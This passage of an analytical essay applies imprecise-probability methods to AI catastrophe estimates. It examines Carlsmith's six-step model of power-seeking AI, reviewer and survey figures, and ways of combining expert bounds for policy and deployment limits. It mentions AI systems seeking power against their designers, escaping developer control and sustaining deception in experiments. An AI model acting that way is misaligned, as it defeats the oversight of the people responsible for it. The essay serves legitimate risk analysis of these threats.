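The agreement depends on the kind of loss. Suppose a hoist's rope breaks if the parcel weighs more than 12 kg. A break would cost 1,000, and a second rope costs 50. The ordinary distribution puts the probability of overload at 4.5%, so the expected loss without the second rope is 45 and the rope isn't worth buying. The valid method gives an upper probability of 8.9%, which raises the upper expected loss to 89 and makes the rope worth buying. Whether that decision is better depends on how often parcels near the limit turn up, which is the information a prior would contain.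 Still, a range of 0 to 8.9% is much narrower than the vacuous range of 0 to 100%. Martin's results are good evidence that a bound can have guaranteed coverage and still be narrow enough to use, at least when there are data and a trusted statistical model.

### Precise and imprecise gamblers

Another way to judge a range is by the decisions it leads to. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, had computer players bet on coins of unknown bias. In each game, a player sees four new tosses and then bets on heads, bets on tails or abstains. A heads ticket that pays 1 has a random price between 0 and 1, and a tails ticket's price is 1 minus that number. The players remember everything they have seen. Each test lasts 1,000 games, with the chance of heads set at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and all players face the same tosses and prices.

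The Bayesian player, Stan, starts with a flat prior and maximises expected winnings. The imprecise players start with a set of priors ranging from strongly favouring tails to strongly favouring heads, and use nine decision rules. Stan had the highest average profit across all the coins. Some imprecise players matched Stan on some coins, but none beat him on any, and they fell behind when the coin was heavily biased. Surprisingly, the cautious players who often abstained were worse than Stan at avoiding net losses, because they passed up good early bets and so had no winnings to offset the bad ones.

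A game in the follow-up study by Peden and colleagues shows the cause. The coin's chance of heads is 0.9, it has landed heads eight times in nine, and a heads ticket costs 0.7. Stan's probability for heads is 82%, so he buys heads. The imprecise player started with priors from 1% to 99% for heads, each counted as 100 imaginary tosses, so nine real tosses have moved the range only to between 8% and 98%. This player uses the study's best-performing rule for imprecise players, a Hurwicz rule with a weight of 3/4 on the best case, and buys tails, a bet with an expected loss of 0.2.

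The set behaves much like Walley's model with s = 100. With s = 2, the range after the same nine tosses would be 73% to 91%. Both ends are above 0.7, so a player following any of the rules would buy heads. Peden and colleagues accept that a set that responds faster to evidence would do better, but say it would represent the player's initial ignorance less faithfully. They call this trade-off the ambiguity dilemma. The dilemma is weaker for Walley's model, because with s = 2 the range for the next toss starts at 0 to 1 and still narrows quickly. The model does, however, make the other assumptions described above.

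The tests also suit Stan, because the five biases are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, as a flat prior would lead one to expect. Stan's success shows that a good prior beats a wide set of priors that barely changes with evidence, but not how an analyst with no idea of the right prior would find one.

The main question in the 2025 study was whether a different learning rule, called Alpha Cut, would help. The rule discards any prior under which the observed data are less than a set fraction, here 75%, as probable as under the best prior. This partly cures inertia. When the bounds start at 0 and 1, a single head raises the lower limit for heads to 75%, but the limit is still 75% after 200 heads in a row, while Stan has reached 99.5%. One head also rules out a fair coin. In the betting tests, Alpha Cut earned no more than ordinary updating with the same decision rule, because it raises the lower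 limits for heads and for tails together. In a variant where players could buy both tickets at 0.6 each, an Alpha Cut player paid 1.20 for a certain return of 1, the kind of sure loss that de Finetti's argument was meant to prevent.

One imprecise player did keep up with Stan. This player used Calibration, a method from the philosopher Henry Kyburg that sets the range to a confidence interval calculated from the tosses so far. The range starts at 0% to 100%, narrows to 25% to 100% after one head, and reaches 99.5% to 100% after 292 heads in a row. The method's main drawback is that someone who updates this way can accept a series of bets over time that is certain to lose overall, unless past choices constrain later ones.

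Calibration matched Stan only when it used 50% confidence intervals. A player with 95% intervals would have a range of 2.5% to 100% after one head, and players with wider intervals earned less. So the ranges that worked best for betting can miss the true chance up to half the time, far more often than a risk analyst who promises guaranteed bounds could allow.

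## Bounds and distributions on the inputs to AI catastrophe estimates

The computer gamblers could learn from a thousand tosses of each coin. No such record exists for catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence, so people estimate the probability by judgement, and their estimates range from less than one in a million to near certainty. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because people are estimating different events over different periods.

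### Different events and different dates

People in the field often quote a "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts his at 99.99%, Elon Musk at about 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25%. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some people mean human extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Axios gives no time frame for any of the figures.

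Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". His range describes a gut feeling. He doesn't claim that evidence rules out 5% or 40%, as a risk analyst would by giving 10% and 20% as bounds.

Surveys define their events more carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what a panel of AI experts thought between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The event was a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Their median answers were:

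| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median differs between the two scenarios by a factor of five for the later dates and more than twelve for 2030. Moving the date from 2030 to 2100 multiplies the median by ten in one scenario and by twenty-five in the other. Asking about a less severe event changes the estimate even more. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

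MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of those risks, the mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10%, assuming that nobody takes further precautions specific to AI. This is at least ten times the Institute's figure for rapid progress by the same year. However, MIT counted a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic, whereas the Institute's threshold was 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people. MIT also reported means rather than medians. If ninety experts say 1% and ten say 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%. Both surveys could therefore have recorded their experts' views correctly, but a single range covering both would not describe anyone's uncertainty about a single quantity.

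### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation avoids some of this confusion by specifying one event and one date. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) estimates the probability that AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems he considers are highly capable, make plans, and understand how power would help them carry those plans out. He breaks the catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

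Open Philanthropy, the funder Carlsmith worked for, asked other people to review the draft and give their own probabilities, which he published in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Nine reviewers gave a definite number for every step. The table shows Carlsmith's figures and the lowest and highest figures among him and those nine.

| Step | Carlsmith | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
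| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 25% | 90% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1% | 80% |
| Some systems in use seek power against their designers' wishes and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% | 90% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 0.5% | 95% |
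| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% |

Carlsmith's answer is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5%. When he tried other values for the steps, the result moved between roughly 1% and 40%. According to a summary of the report, *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, he raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later.

The twelve reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a ratio of over three million. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, mainly because he assigned 0.1% to the third step and 0.5% to the fifth. He still rejects the argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he says that it depends on a strong form of the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power useful, and that none of the leading defences establishes that form. Nate Soares gave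 the highest estimate. He expects civilisation to respond so incompetently that even a fairly easy safety problem would probably defeat it. Apart from Thorstad and an anonymous computer scientist who gave less than 0.001%, every reviewer gave at least 0.4%.

### Froolow's 1.6%

Carlsmith and his reviewers used a single number for each input and multiplied them. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Froolow (2022), a health economist, argues that this hides how likely the risk is to be very low. He wrote the paper for a competition run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder that put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is developed. The fund had said that an estimate as low as 3% would change its priorities.

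He surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. He adapted Carlsmith's steps, assuming that AGI is invented and dropping the 2070 deadline. He also added a step to exclude cases in which someone deliberately orders an AI to cause the catastrophe. The average answers to his six questions ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product is 18.7%.

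Froolow then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate how many alien civilisations exist. He picked one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. A single low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a product of 1.3%, even if the sixth answer is 100%.

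About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%. In his chart, 33.2% were below 1% and 7.6% were above 35%, although he writes that about 38% were very low. To summarise the whole set, he converted each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds and converted the result back to a probability, which gave 1.6%. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that funders should spend much more on finding out whether we do.

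### Which average to act on

Readers of the essay objected that a geometric mean is not the probability on which anyone should act. The valve manager shows why. For her two equally likely failure rates, 1% and 19%, the geometric mean of the odds is

√(1/99 × 19/81) = 0.0487

which is a probability of 4.6%. This is below her 5% threshold, so she would wrongly leave the valve in place. As the averaging argument showed, the probability she needs for a single event is the ordinary mean, 10%.

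Froolow's own distribution is inconsistent with acting on 1.6%. If there really is a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, that possibility alone contributes at least

0.076 × 0.35 = 0.027

to the probability of catastrophe, before counting any of the other cases. The ordinary mean of his 5,000 products is 9.65%. This is well above the 3% that would have changed the Future Fund's priorities.

Froolow attributed the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to taking uncertainty seriously, but the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, however uncertain the factors are. The ordinary means of the six sets of answers multiply to 9.74%, almost exactly what the sampling gave. The 18.7% was higher because Froolow used geometric means of odds for the separate steps as well as for the final product. A geometric mean of odds can lie above the ordinary mean when answers are mostly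 high, which raised the starting figure, and it lies below the ordinary mean when a product is usually low, which lowered the final one.

Defenders of the geometric mean point out that it has done well in large tests at combining several forecasters' answers to one question. That is a reasonable argument for using it on forecasts that people actually made, but none of Froolow's respondents made the 5,000 forecasts. When he instead multiplied each person's own six answers and combined those products, the geometric mean of odds was 2.3%. His respondents had also directly stated an overall probability of catastrophe, and the geometric mean of odds for those answers was 23.2%. Since both figures use the same kind of average, the choice of average can't explain the tenfold difference. Many people's answers to the six steps apparently didn't multiply to anything close to the overall probability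 they stated.

### Whether splitting an event into steps makes it look unlikely

Some critics blame the division of the estimate into steps. People who are unsure tend to answer near 50%, and if catastrophe requires six steps, six answers of 50% multiply to 1.6%. If the six steps are instead things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same answers give a 98.4% probability of catastrophe. The person knows nothing about any step in either case, so the difference comes entirely from how the questions are framed.

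People also find it hard to answer each question as if the earlier steps had happened. Someone might put the chance of harmful power-seeking at 40% in general. But the fourth question is about a world where such systems exist, people badly want to use them, and safe ones are hard to build, so the answer should probably be higher. Forgetting this at each step makes the product too low. Soares and another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, raised this problem, which forecasters call the multiple-stage fallacy. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, yet he put the overall probability at 65%.

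A chain of steps can also leave out other routes to the same disaster. Carlsmith himself observes that as more organisations become able to build these systems, the chance grows that at least one of them will be careless or overconfident. Suppose twenty developers each have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97²⁰ = 0.46

If they all succeed or fail together, because the safety problem is either easy for everyone or hard for everyone, the risk is only 3%. Positive dependence therefore lowers the risk when any one failure is enough to cause catastrophe, but it raises the average for a chain in which every step must happen. An analyst can't tell whether dependence raises or lowers an estimate of AI risk without knowing which structure applies.

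Froolow tried merging some of his six steps, leaving four. This reduced the share of very low products but hardly changed the geometric mean. The test suggests that his result doesn't depend much on having exactly six steps, but it doesn't add any new routes to catastrophe. He acknowledges that his model in effect considers only one AGI, and that the next might not be contained even if the first is.

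The choice of model can also bias the estimate upward. A model that lists every way things could go wrong and gives each a middling probability will make catastrophe look almost inevitable. Neither interval arithmetic nor sampling can correct this bias, because both start after someone has chosen the formula.

### The reviewers' answers combined three ways

The ten complete sets of answers, Carlsmith's included, show how much the method of combination matters. They all concern the same event by the same date, and the formula stays fixed. Interval arithmetic takes the lowest answer for each step and then the highest:

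lower limit = 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0000000125

upper limit = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.54

The risk is between one in 80 million and 54%. The widths of the six ranges add up to 7.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 12 for the six-factor chain.

For the independent version, treat the ten answers to each step as equally credible and choose among them separately for each step, as Froolow did. The average product is the product of the six column means:

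0.622 × 0.685 × 0.510 × 0.583 × 0.520 × 0.849 = 0.056

Strong positive dependence can be represented by grouping the lowest answer to each of the six steps, then the second-lowest, and so on up to the highest. Multiplying the six answers in each group gives ten products that average 16.2%, the highest average that any form of dependence could produce from these answers.

A natural case in between is to keep each person's six answers together. Shuffling answers between people can badly distort their views. If one expert gives 10% to all six steps and another gives 99% to all six, their own estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If you draw each step from either expert at random, the average falls to 2.6%, because most samples mix the first expert's low probabilities with the second's high ones.

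| How the answers are combined | Lowest risk | Highest risk | Average risk | Chance that the risk exceeds 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval product | 0.000001% | 54% | Anywhere between | 0 to 100% |
| Independent steps | 0.000001% | 54% | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Each person's answers together | 0.00002% | 44% | 10.6% | 10% |
| Strongest positive dependence | 0.000001% | 54% | 16.2% | 20% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the average. It had a similar effect in Froolow's survey, raising the mean from about 9.7% to 17.3%. Froolow did not think an error of this size mattered much when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. That is fair for the average, but the chance of a very high risk is far more sensitive to dependence between the answers. In the table, that chance rises from 0.4% to 10% when each person's answers stay together, and to 20% with the strongest dependence.

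The geometric mean of the probabilities doesn't reflect this. It is 1.4% in all three of the lower rows, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are related. Someone who reported only the geometric mean would therefore give the same figure whether the chance of a risk above 35% was 0.4% or 20%.

Dependence raises the average only threefold here, from 5.6% to 16.2%, compared with about 370-fold for log-uniform factors in the six-factor chain. The increase is smaller because most of the reviewers' answers lie between 20% and 95%. Only the answers for the third and fifth steps span orders of magnitude, and one person's answers account for both of those wide ranges.

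Without Thorstad's answers, the lower limit of the interval rises 15,000-fold, from one in 80 million to about one in 5,300. The geometric mean rises from 1.4% to 4.7%, while the average for independent steps rises only from 5.6% to 7.5%. Shuffling also gives his answers more influence than anyone else's. He is one of ten people, but 19% of the independent samples contain at least one of his two tiny numbers, and the product of each such sample is below 0.3%.

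The interval includes nearly all the figures people now argue about. Froolow's 1.6%, Carlsmith's 5%, his later figure of more than 10% and the ranges from Hinton and Amodei all fall inside it, even before allowing for their different events and dates. Its upper bound of 54% excludes Yampolskiy's 99.99%, Soares's 77% and Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65%, but this is not evidence against those views. The calculation omits Soares because he didn't answer all six questions, and his 77% is the product of the three probabilities he did give. For Kokotajlo, the calculation uses his six answers rather than his overall estimate.

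### A range across experts is not a bound on the truth

An expert's uncertainty and a disagreement between experts can produce the same range. Carlsmith got his range of 1% to 40% by varying his own assumptions. The range of 25% to 90% for the first step shows only that one reviewer said 25% and another said 90%. Each might have accepted much higher or lower values, but the table doesn't record this. Froolow's survey doesn't either, because he asked for single numbers. Some respondents told him that their real opinions were more complicated, for example with likely values clustered near both the bottom and the top of the scale.

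Adding an expert to a panel can widen the range of its answers but never narrow it, even if the new expert has settled the question with an excellent study. If ten experts have all read the same mistaken paper, their answers may fall in a narrow range that excludes the true value. The 95% intervals discussed earlier came from a procedure with a known error rate, but nobody knows how often the true value lies between the lowest and highest answers of a panel on AI catastrophe.

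We can treat the panel as a credal set, with each expert as one member. If we keep each person's answers together, the lower and upper probabilities are 0.00002% and 44%. These are correct bounds on what these ten people think. They are bounds on a reasonable person's opinion only if we also assume that every reasonable opinion lies within that range, which is a bold assumption given the missing reviewers.

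Froolow's "33.2% chance" of living in a world with a risk below 1% is the share of his shuffled answers that fell below 1%. Reading it as a probability also requires assuming that exactly one respondent is right about each step, that all respondents are equally likely to be right, and that who is right about one step is independent of who is right about the others. He partly accepts this point, saying that his headline number describes what people interested in AI believe and is only as good as their judgement.

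The distinction also affects Froolow's advice to funders. The valve manager could justify paying for a test because she knew there were two suppliers and that the test would distinguish them. Froolow's distribution also has two groups, a large one of low-risk worlds and a small one of high-risk worlds, but it reflects disagreement among people, not a discoverable fact that separates the groups. The research he recommends, on whether people could contain a hostile AI, may well be worth its cost, but we can't infer how much to pay for it from the shape of his chart.

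### When the list of possibilities is incomplete

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, doubts that anyone can justify either a number or a range. He is commenting on a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in which humanity has four layers of protection: science never produces extremely powerful AI, people ban it, its goals turn out to be harmless, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail. Someone with no idea about any of them might give each a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The probability of destruction is then 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

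He first shows that this depends on how finely one describes the layers. The best way to detect dangerous AI may be to use other AI systems. That is impossible if the goals of AI systems can't be trusted, which is what the failure of the third layer means. If half of the ways to detect dangerous systems rely on trustworthy AI, the fourth layer's chance of success drops from 50% to 25%, and the result becomes

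0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.094

Grossi calls this an increase of roughly a third, but it is actually a half. He admits that the calculation relies on the controversial principle of treating unknown possibilities as equally likely, which is Laplace's principle. Here, the principle gives a different answer after someone learns only how to divide up a category.

Grossi's main argument uses an old distinction from economics between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are unknown or don't exist. One source of uncertainty is that the list of layers may leave out ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If we add a fifth layer to represent them and give it a 50% chance of failing, the probability of destruction halves to 3.1%. If that layer contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of failing, the probability falls to 0.39%. We can't estimate how many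 such ways there are, and we don't know how they would interact with the layers already listed. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the unknown layer either a number or a range, and that the same is probably true of the whole estimate. The most we can offer is a figure conditional on what the unknown layer contains.

This goes slightly too far. Whatever the unknown layer contains, destruction requires the other four layers to fail too, so the probability of destruction can't exceed the probability that those four fail. If that is 6.25%, the range is 0 to 6.25%, with no assumption about how the layers interact. Grossi has shown that the lower limit is 0. This still undermines any attempt to prove that the risk is above some positive amount, but an upper limit could settle a decision if it were below the action threshold.

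The other kind of uncertainty he describes, about what happens when people try to put a layer in place, could undermine the upper limit. In his example, a frightening accident persuades governments to restrict AI research, and funding disappears. A powerful system still arrives, more slowly and mostly by improving itself, but people are less able to control it because safety research stopped too. The attempt at one layer has therefore weakened another. The new system might also conclude from the attempted ban that humanity is a threat to it. Multiplying conditional probabilities is still valid, but each probability must allow for everything people did while the earlier layers were failing, which isn't achieved by giving each layer 50% because nothing is known about it.

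The model also assumes that one working layer is enough to save humanity. If a ban could hold while people lost control of a system too weak for it to cover, destruction would not require all four layers to fail. The 6.25% upper limit would then no longer apply, and with unknown ways both to survive and to fail, the only range left would be 0 to 1. An analyst who wants a narrower range has to claim that the list of routes to disaster is nearly complete, and neither the reviewers' probabilities nor Froolow's survey provides evidence of that.

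## Using wide bounds in AI policy and deployment decisions

Officials have to set rules for AI before anyone can show that the list of routes to disaster is nearly complete. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, advises them not to rely on a single probability. His argument starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is 1/6 if the unseen faces are all blank and 4/6 if they all have stars.

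Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper one Plausibility. The terms come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of reasoning about evidence that doesn't require the weight for a statement and the weight against it to add up to 1. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a statement, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. He records both in a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, so

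Belief = C and Plausibility = C + I

The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Lohn also gives a single probability for the star, C / (C + N), which is 1/3 because one of the three visible faces has a star. This assumes that the unseen faces resemble the seen ones. Someone who gives each unseen face an even chance of a star gets 5/12 instead. The gap between these answers grows with ignorance. In one study, a group worried about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 25%. Lohn points out that this could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], where the evidence fully supports a figure of 25%, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where there is hardly any evidence either way. Splitting the ignorance in the second triplet evenly gives 49.9% instead. Turning a triplet into a probability therefore requires choosing a prior, which is an old problem.

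His AI examples show the difference between what researchers can count and what they can't. In one experiment, AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time, and in simulated nuclear crises they advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of runs. More runs would make these frequencies more precise, but wouldn't show how society would respond to deceptive systems or how far leaders in a real crisis would defer to a machine.

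Triplets can also show where two groups disagree. A sceptical group in the same study put extinction at 0.1%, 250 times lower than the worried group's figure. The two groups could still have the same Belief of 0.0005, with the sceptics at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against extinction. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups, since the worried one cited cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one, and the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. To find out, he recommends that officials keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

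Those are good questions, and they elicit information that the Carlsmith reviewers' single numbers left out. The numerical answers are harder to interpret. In the die example, a Belief of 1/6 means one face out of six. An expert who says that the evidence against extinction has a strength of 0.003 has nothing comparable to count, so Cooke's demand for an operational definition applies fully here.

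### Two experts, several answers

Combining experts' opinions causes more trouble. Lohn's example is a murder trial. Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one killer, they can't both be reliable, yet multiplying 0.8 by 0.75 gives that impossible case a weight of 60%. The remaining 40% is split into 20% for Mustard's guilt, 15% for Plum's and 5% for neither witness being reliable.

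Dempster's rule discards the conflicting 60% and scales up the rest, so Mustard's guilt has a Belief of 50% and a Plausibility of 62.5%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives 20% and 85%, a range about five times as wide from the same testimony.

Lohn then considers two AI experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. The analyst must decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or certainty that there will be no catastrophe. The analyst might also regard each expert as only 30% reliable and assign the other 70% to ignorance.

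| How the analyst reads the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

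Logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging, is for experts who have read the same evidence. The other two rules are for experts with independent evidence.

The 4.2% looks odd because it is far below either expert's figure. Dempster's rule treats 15% and 20% as two separate pieces of evidence *against* catastrophe, which is right if both experts started from even odds. If both had started at 1%, their figures would be evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes's rule would combine them into 81%. The triplets don't record the experts' starting probabilities, so the analyst can't choose between 4.2% and 81% from the triplets alone.

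Lohn acknowledges that no combination rule is always right, that some produce paradoxes, and that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability. He also accepts that these measures try to "quantify the unknowable" and might be less accurate than probabilities because forecasters have had less practice with them. He recommends them for communication rather than accuracy. For that purpose, the two questions are worth asking even if nobody combines the answers. An official who receives a combined range should ask which rule produced it.

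### Whether any of these numbers should guide policy

Lohn still wants experts to supply numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments using the existing estimates to restrict what people may do. They start from the principle that a state cannot legitimately limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a probability that supports a restriction needs a justification the public can examine.

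They recognise three ways to justify a probability estimate. The first is past frequency, which works for car insurance because insurers have records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to large ones, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. The third is personal judgement. In a long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

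A good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much either. Someone can forecast elections well and still say 1% for events whose true chance is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that exposing a forecaster who never goes below 1% through average scores could take a hundred million forecasts or more, and they call such a bias "simply empirically undetectable". This is too strong, because the bias is easier to detect if you look only at the events given 1%. If those forecasts are right, about three in 300 unrelated events should happen, and the chance of seeing none is only 5%. But nobody has 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, so their objection still holds for forecasts of that risk.

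Analysts who report bounds concede most of this objection. An analyst who reports a range of 0 to 1 agrees that the evidence doesn't support a number, and one who reports 0.25% to 12% has to justify those endpoints just as a forecaster has to justify 3%. The Carlsmith reviews showed why the spread of a panel's answers doesn't justify the endpoints.

However, bounds work very well for the policy that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They want governments to choose measures that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Suppose a system for reporting AI accidents costs 10, brings 12 in ordinary benefits such as more reliable products, and does not raise the risk of catastrophe. It is better than doing nothing whatever the probability of catastrophe, so even vacuous bounds of 0 to 1 settle the choice. By contrast, if a ban on some kind of AI system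 costs 100, has no other benefits and would prevent a loss of 1,000,000, it is worth having only when the probability of that loss is above one in 10,000, and vacuous bounds can't show that it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk, a claim they promise to defend in a later essay. A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that a policy should also be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high, which is a fair amendment. The reporting example meets this requirement through the condition that the system doesn't raise the risk.

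Lohn draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance, which he expects to produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". But Plausibility is high for any claim that nobody has evidence against. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether you would take them seriously if they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. You wouldn't, although you might struggle to cite much evidence that aliens won't land. A Plausibility near 100% is a reason to look for evidence, but it can't by itself justify an expensive precaution.

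### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians judge a prior by whether it represents the person's state of knowledge. A distribution over an unknown chance, like the valve manager's, can do that even when the evidence is thin, so Bayesians reject the premise that a probability needs evidence to warrant it.

Defenders of ranges respond with a harder case. They ask what prior a person would assign to the claim that, in a thousand years, a superintelligent AI descended from ours will have values close to those of people alive today, and why that number represents the person's knowledge better than another would. The person might fail to answer because no single prior fits, because one fits but the person has never worked it out, or because the person can only approximate it. Lindley would accept the last two explanations and Walley would insist on the first, but an official who consults the person gets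 a range whichever is right.

The Bayesian reply also answers a different question from the one Narayanan and Kapoor ask. They don't object to companies or private individuals acting on their own probabilities, but they doubt that a minister whose only support is a private belief that the risk is 2% can impose burdens on people who believe it is 0.01%. A stronger Bayesian reply is that a minister who imposes nothing also acts on a view of the risk, one that the people who would suffer in a catastrophe haven't agreed to either. Since neither choice is neutral, somebody has to decide which side must produce the evidence.

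### Three bounds and one limit

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission has made this decision for reactors, using a benchmark of 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) per reactor per year for core damage. Such damage is serious but need not harm the public. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that nuclear analysts estimate how often the core will be damaged, then the chance that the containment building fails, and finally the effects on health and the environment. The closest AI equivalent to core damage is therefore an early failure that other safeguards might still contain, such as a system escaping its developer's control. A limit for human extinction would presumably have to be far lower.

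Suppose a regulator sets 10⁻⁴ as the highest acceptable annual probability that a given AI system escapes control. Three developers apply to deploy systems, and each submits bounds spanning three orders of magnitude.

| Bounds on the annual probability | Developer must prove safety | Regulator must prove danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ | Deploy | Deploy |
| 10⁻³ to 1 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | Refuse | Deploy |

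If the bounds run from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, the system meets the limit wherever the true value lies between them, so the developer can deploy it without refining the estimate. If they run from 10⁻³ to 1, even a better estimate within them would be above the limit, so the developer has to change the system, for instance by adding safeguards.

The bounds run from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and the limit of 10⁻⁴ falls between them, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must prove the system safe, the regulator refuses it because the upper bound is above the limit. The system goes ahead if the regulator must instead prove it dangerous, since the lower bound is below the limit. These two standards of proof are legal forms of the worst-case and best-case rules, and the legislature has chosen between them before seeing any particular system.

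A regulator could avoid the question by using an average. With a log-uniform distribution from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, the mean is

(0.001 − 0.000001) / ln 1,000 = 0.000145

which is above the limit, so the regulator refuses. Now suppose the developer withdraws the study that ruled out values below 10⁻⁶, and the range becomes 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³. The mean falls to 0.000087 and the system passes. Knowing less has turned a refusal into an approval, much as poor tracking data made a satellite collision look unlikely. A regulator who uses averages needs a rule against this, such as requiring the developer to defend the shape of the distribution as well as its ends.

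Experience alone could hardly bring the upper bound below the limit, because under Walley's model with s = 2, the regulator would need about 20,000 system-years without an escape. Running 20,000 copies of one system for a year wouldn't count, because the copies share the same flaws and so aren't separate trials. The limit also applies to each system individually, so if 100 different systems each just meet it, the chance that at least one escapes in a given year could be as high as 1%.

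The burden of proof also affects what people try to find out. If the regulator must prove danger, a developer gains from ignorance, since skipping a test leaves the lower bound where it was. If the developer must prove safety, it has a reason to run the tests but also to leave awkward scenarios out of the model.

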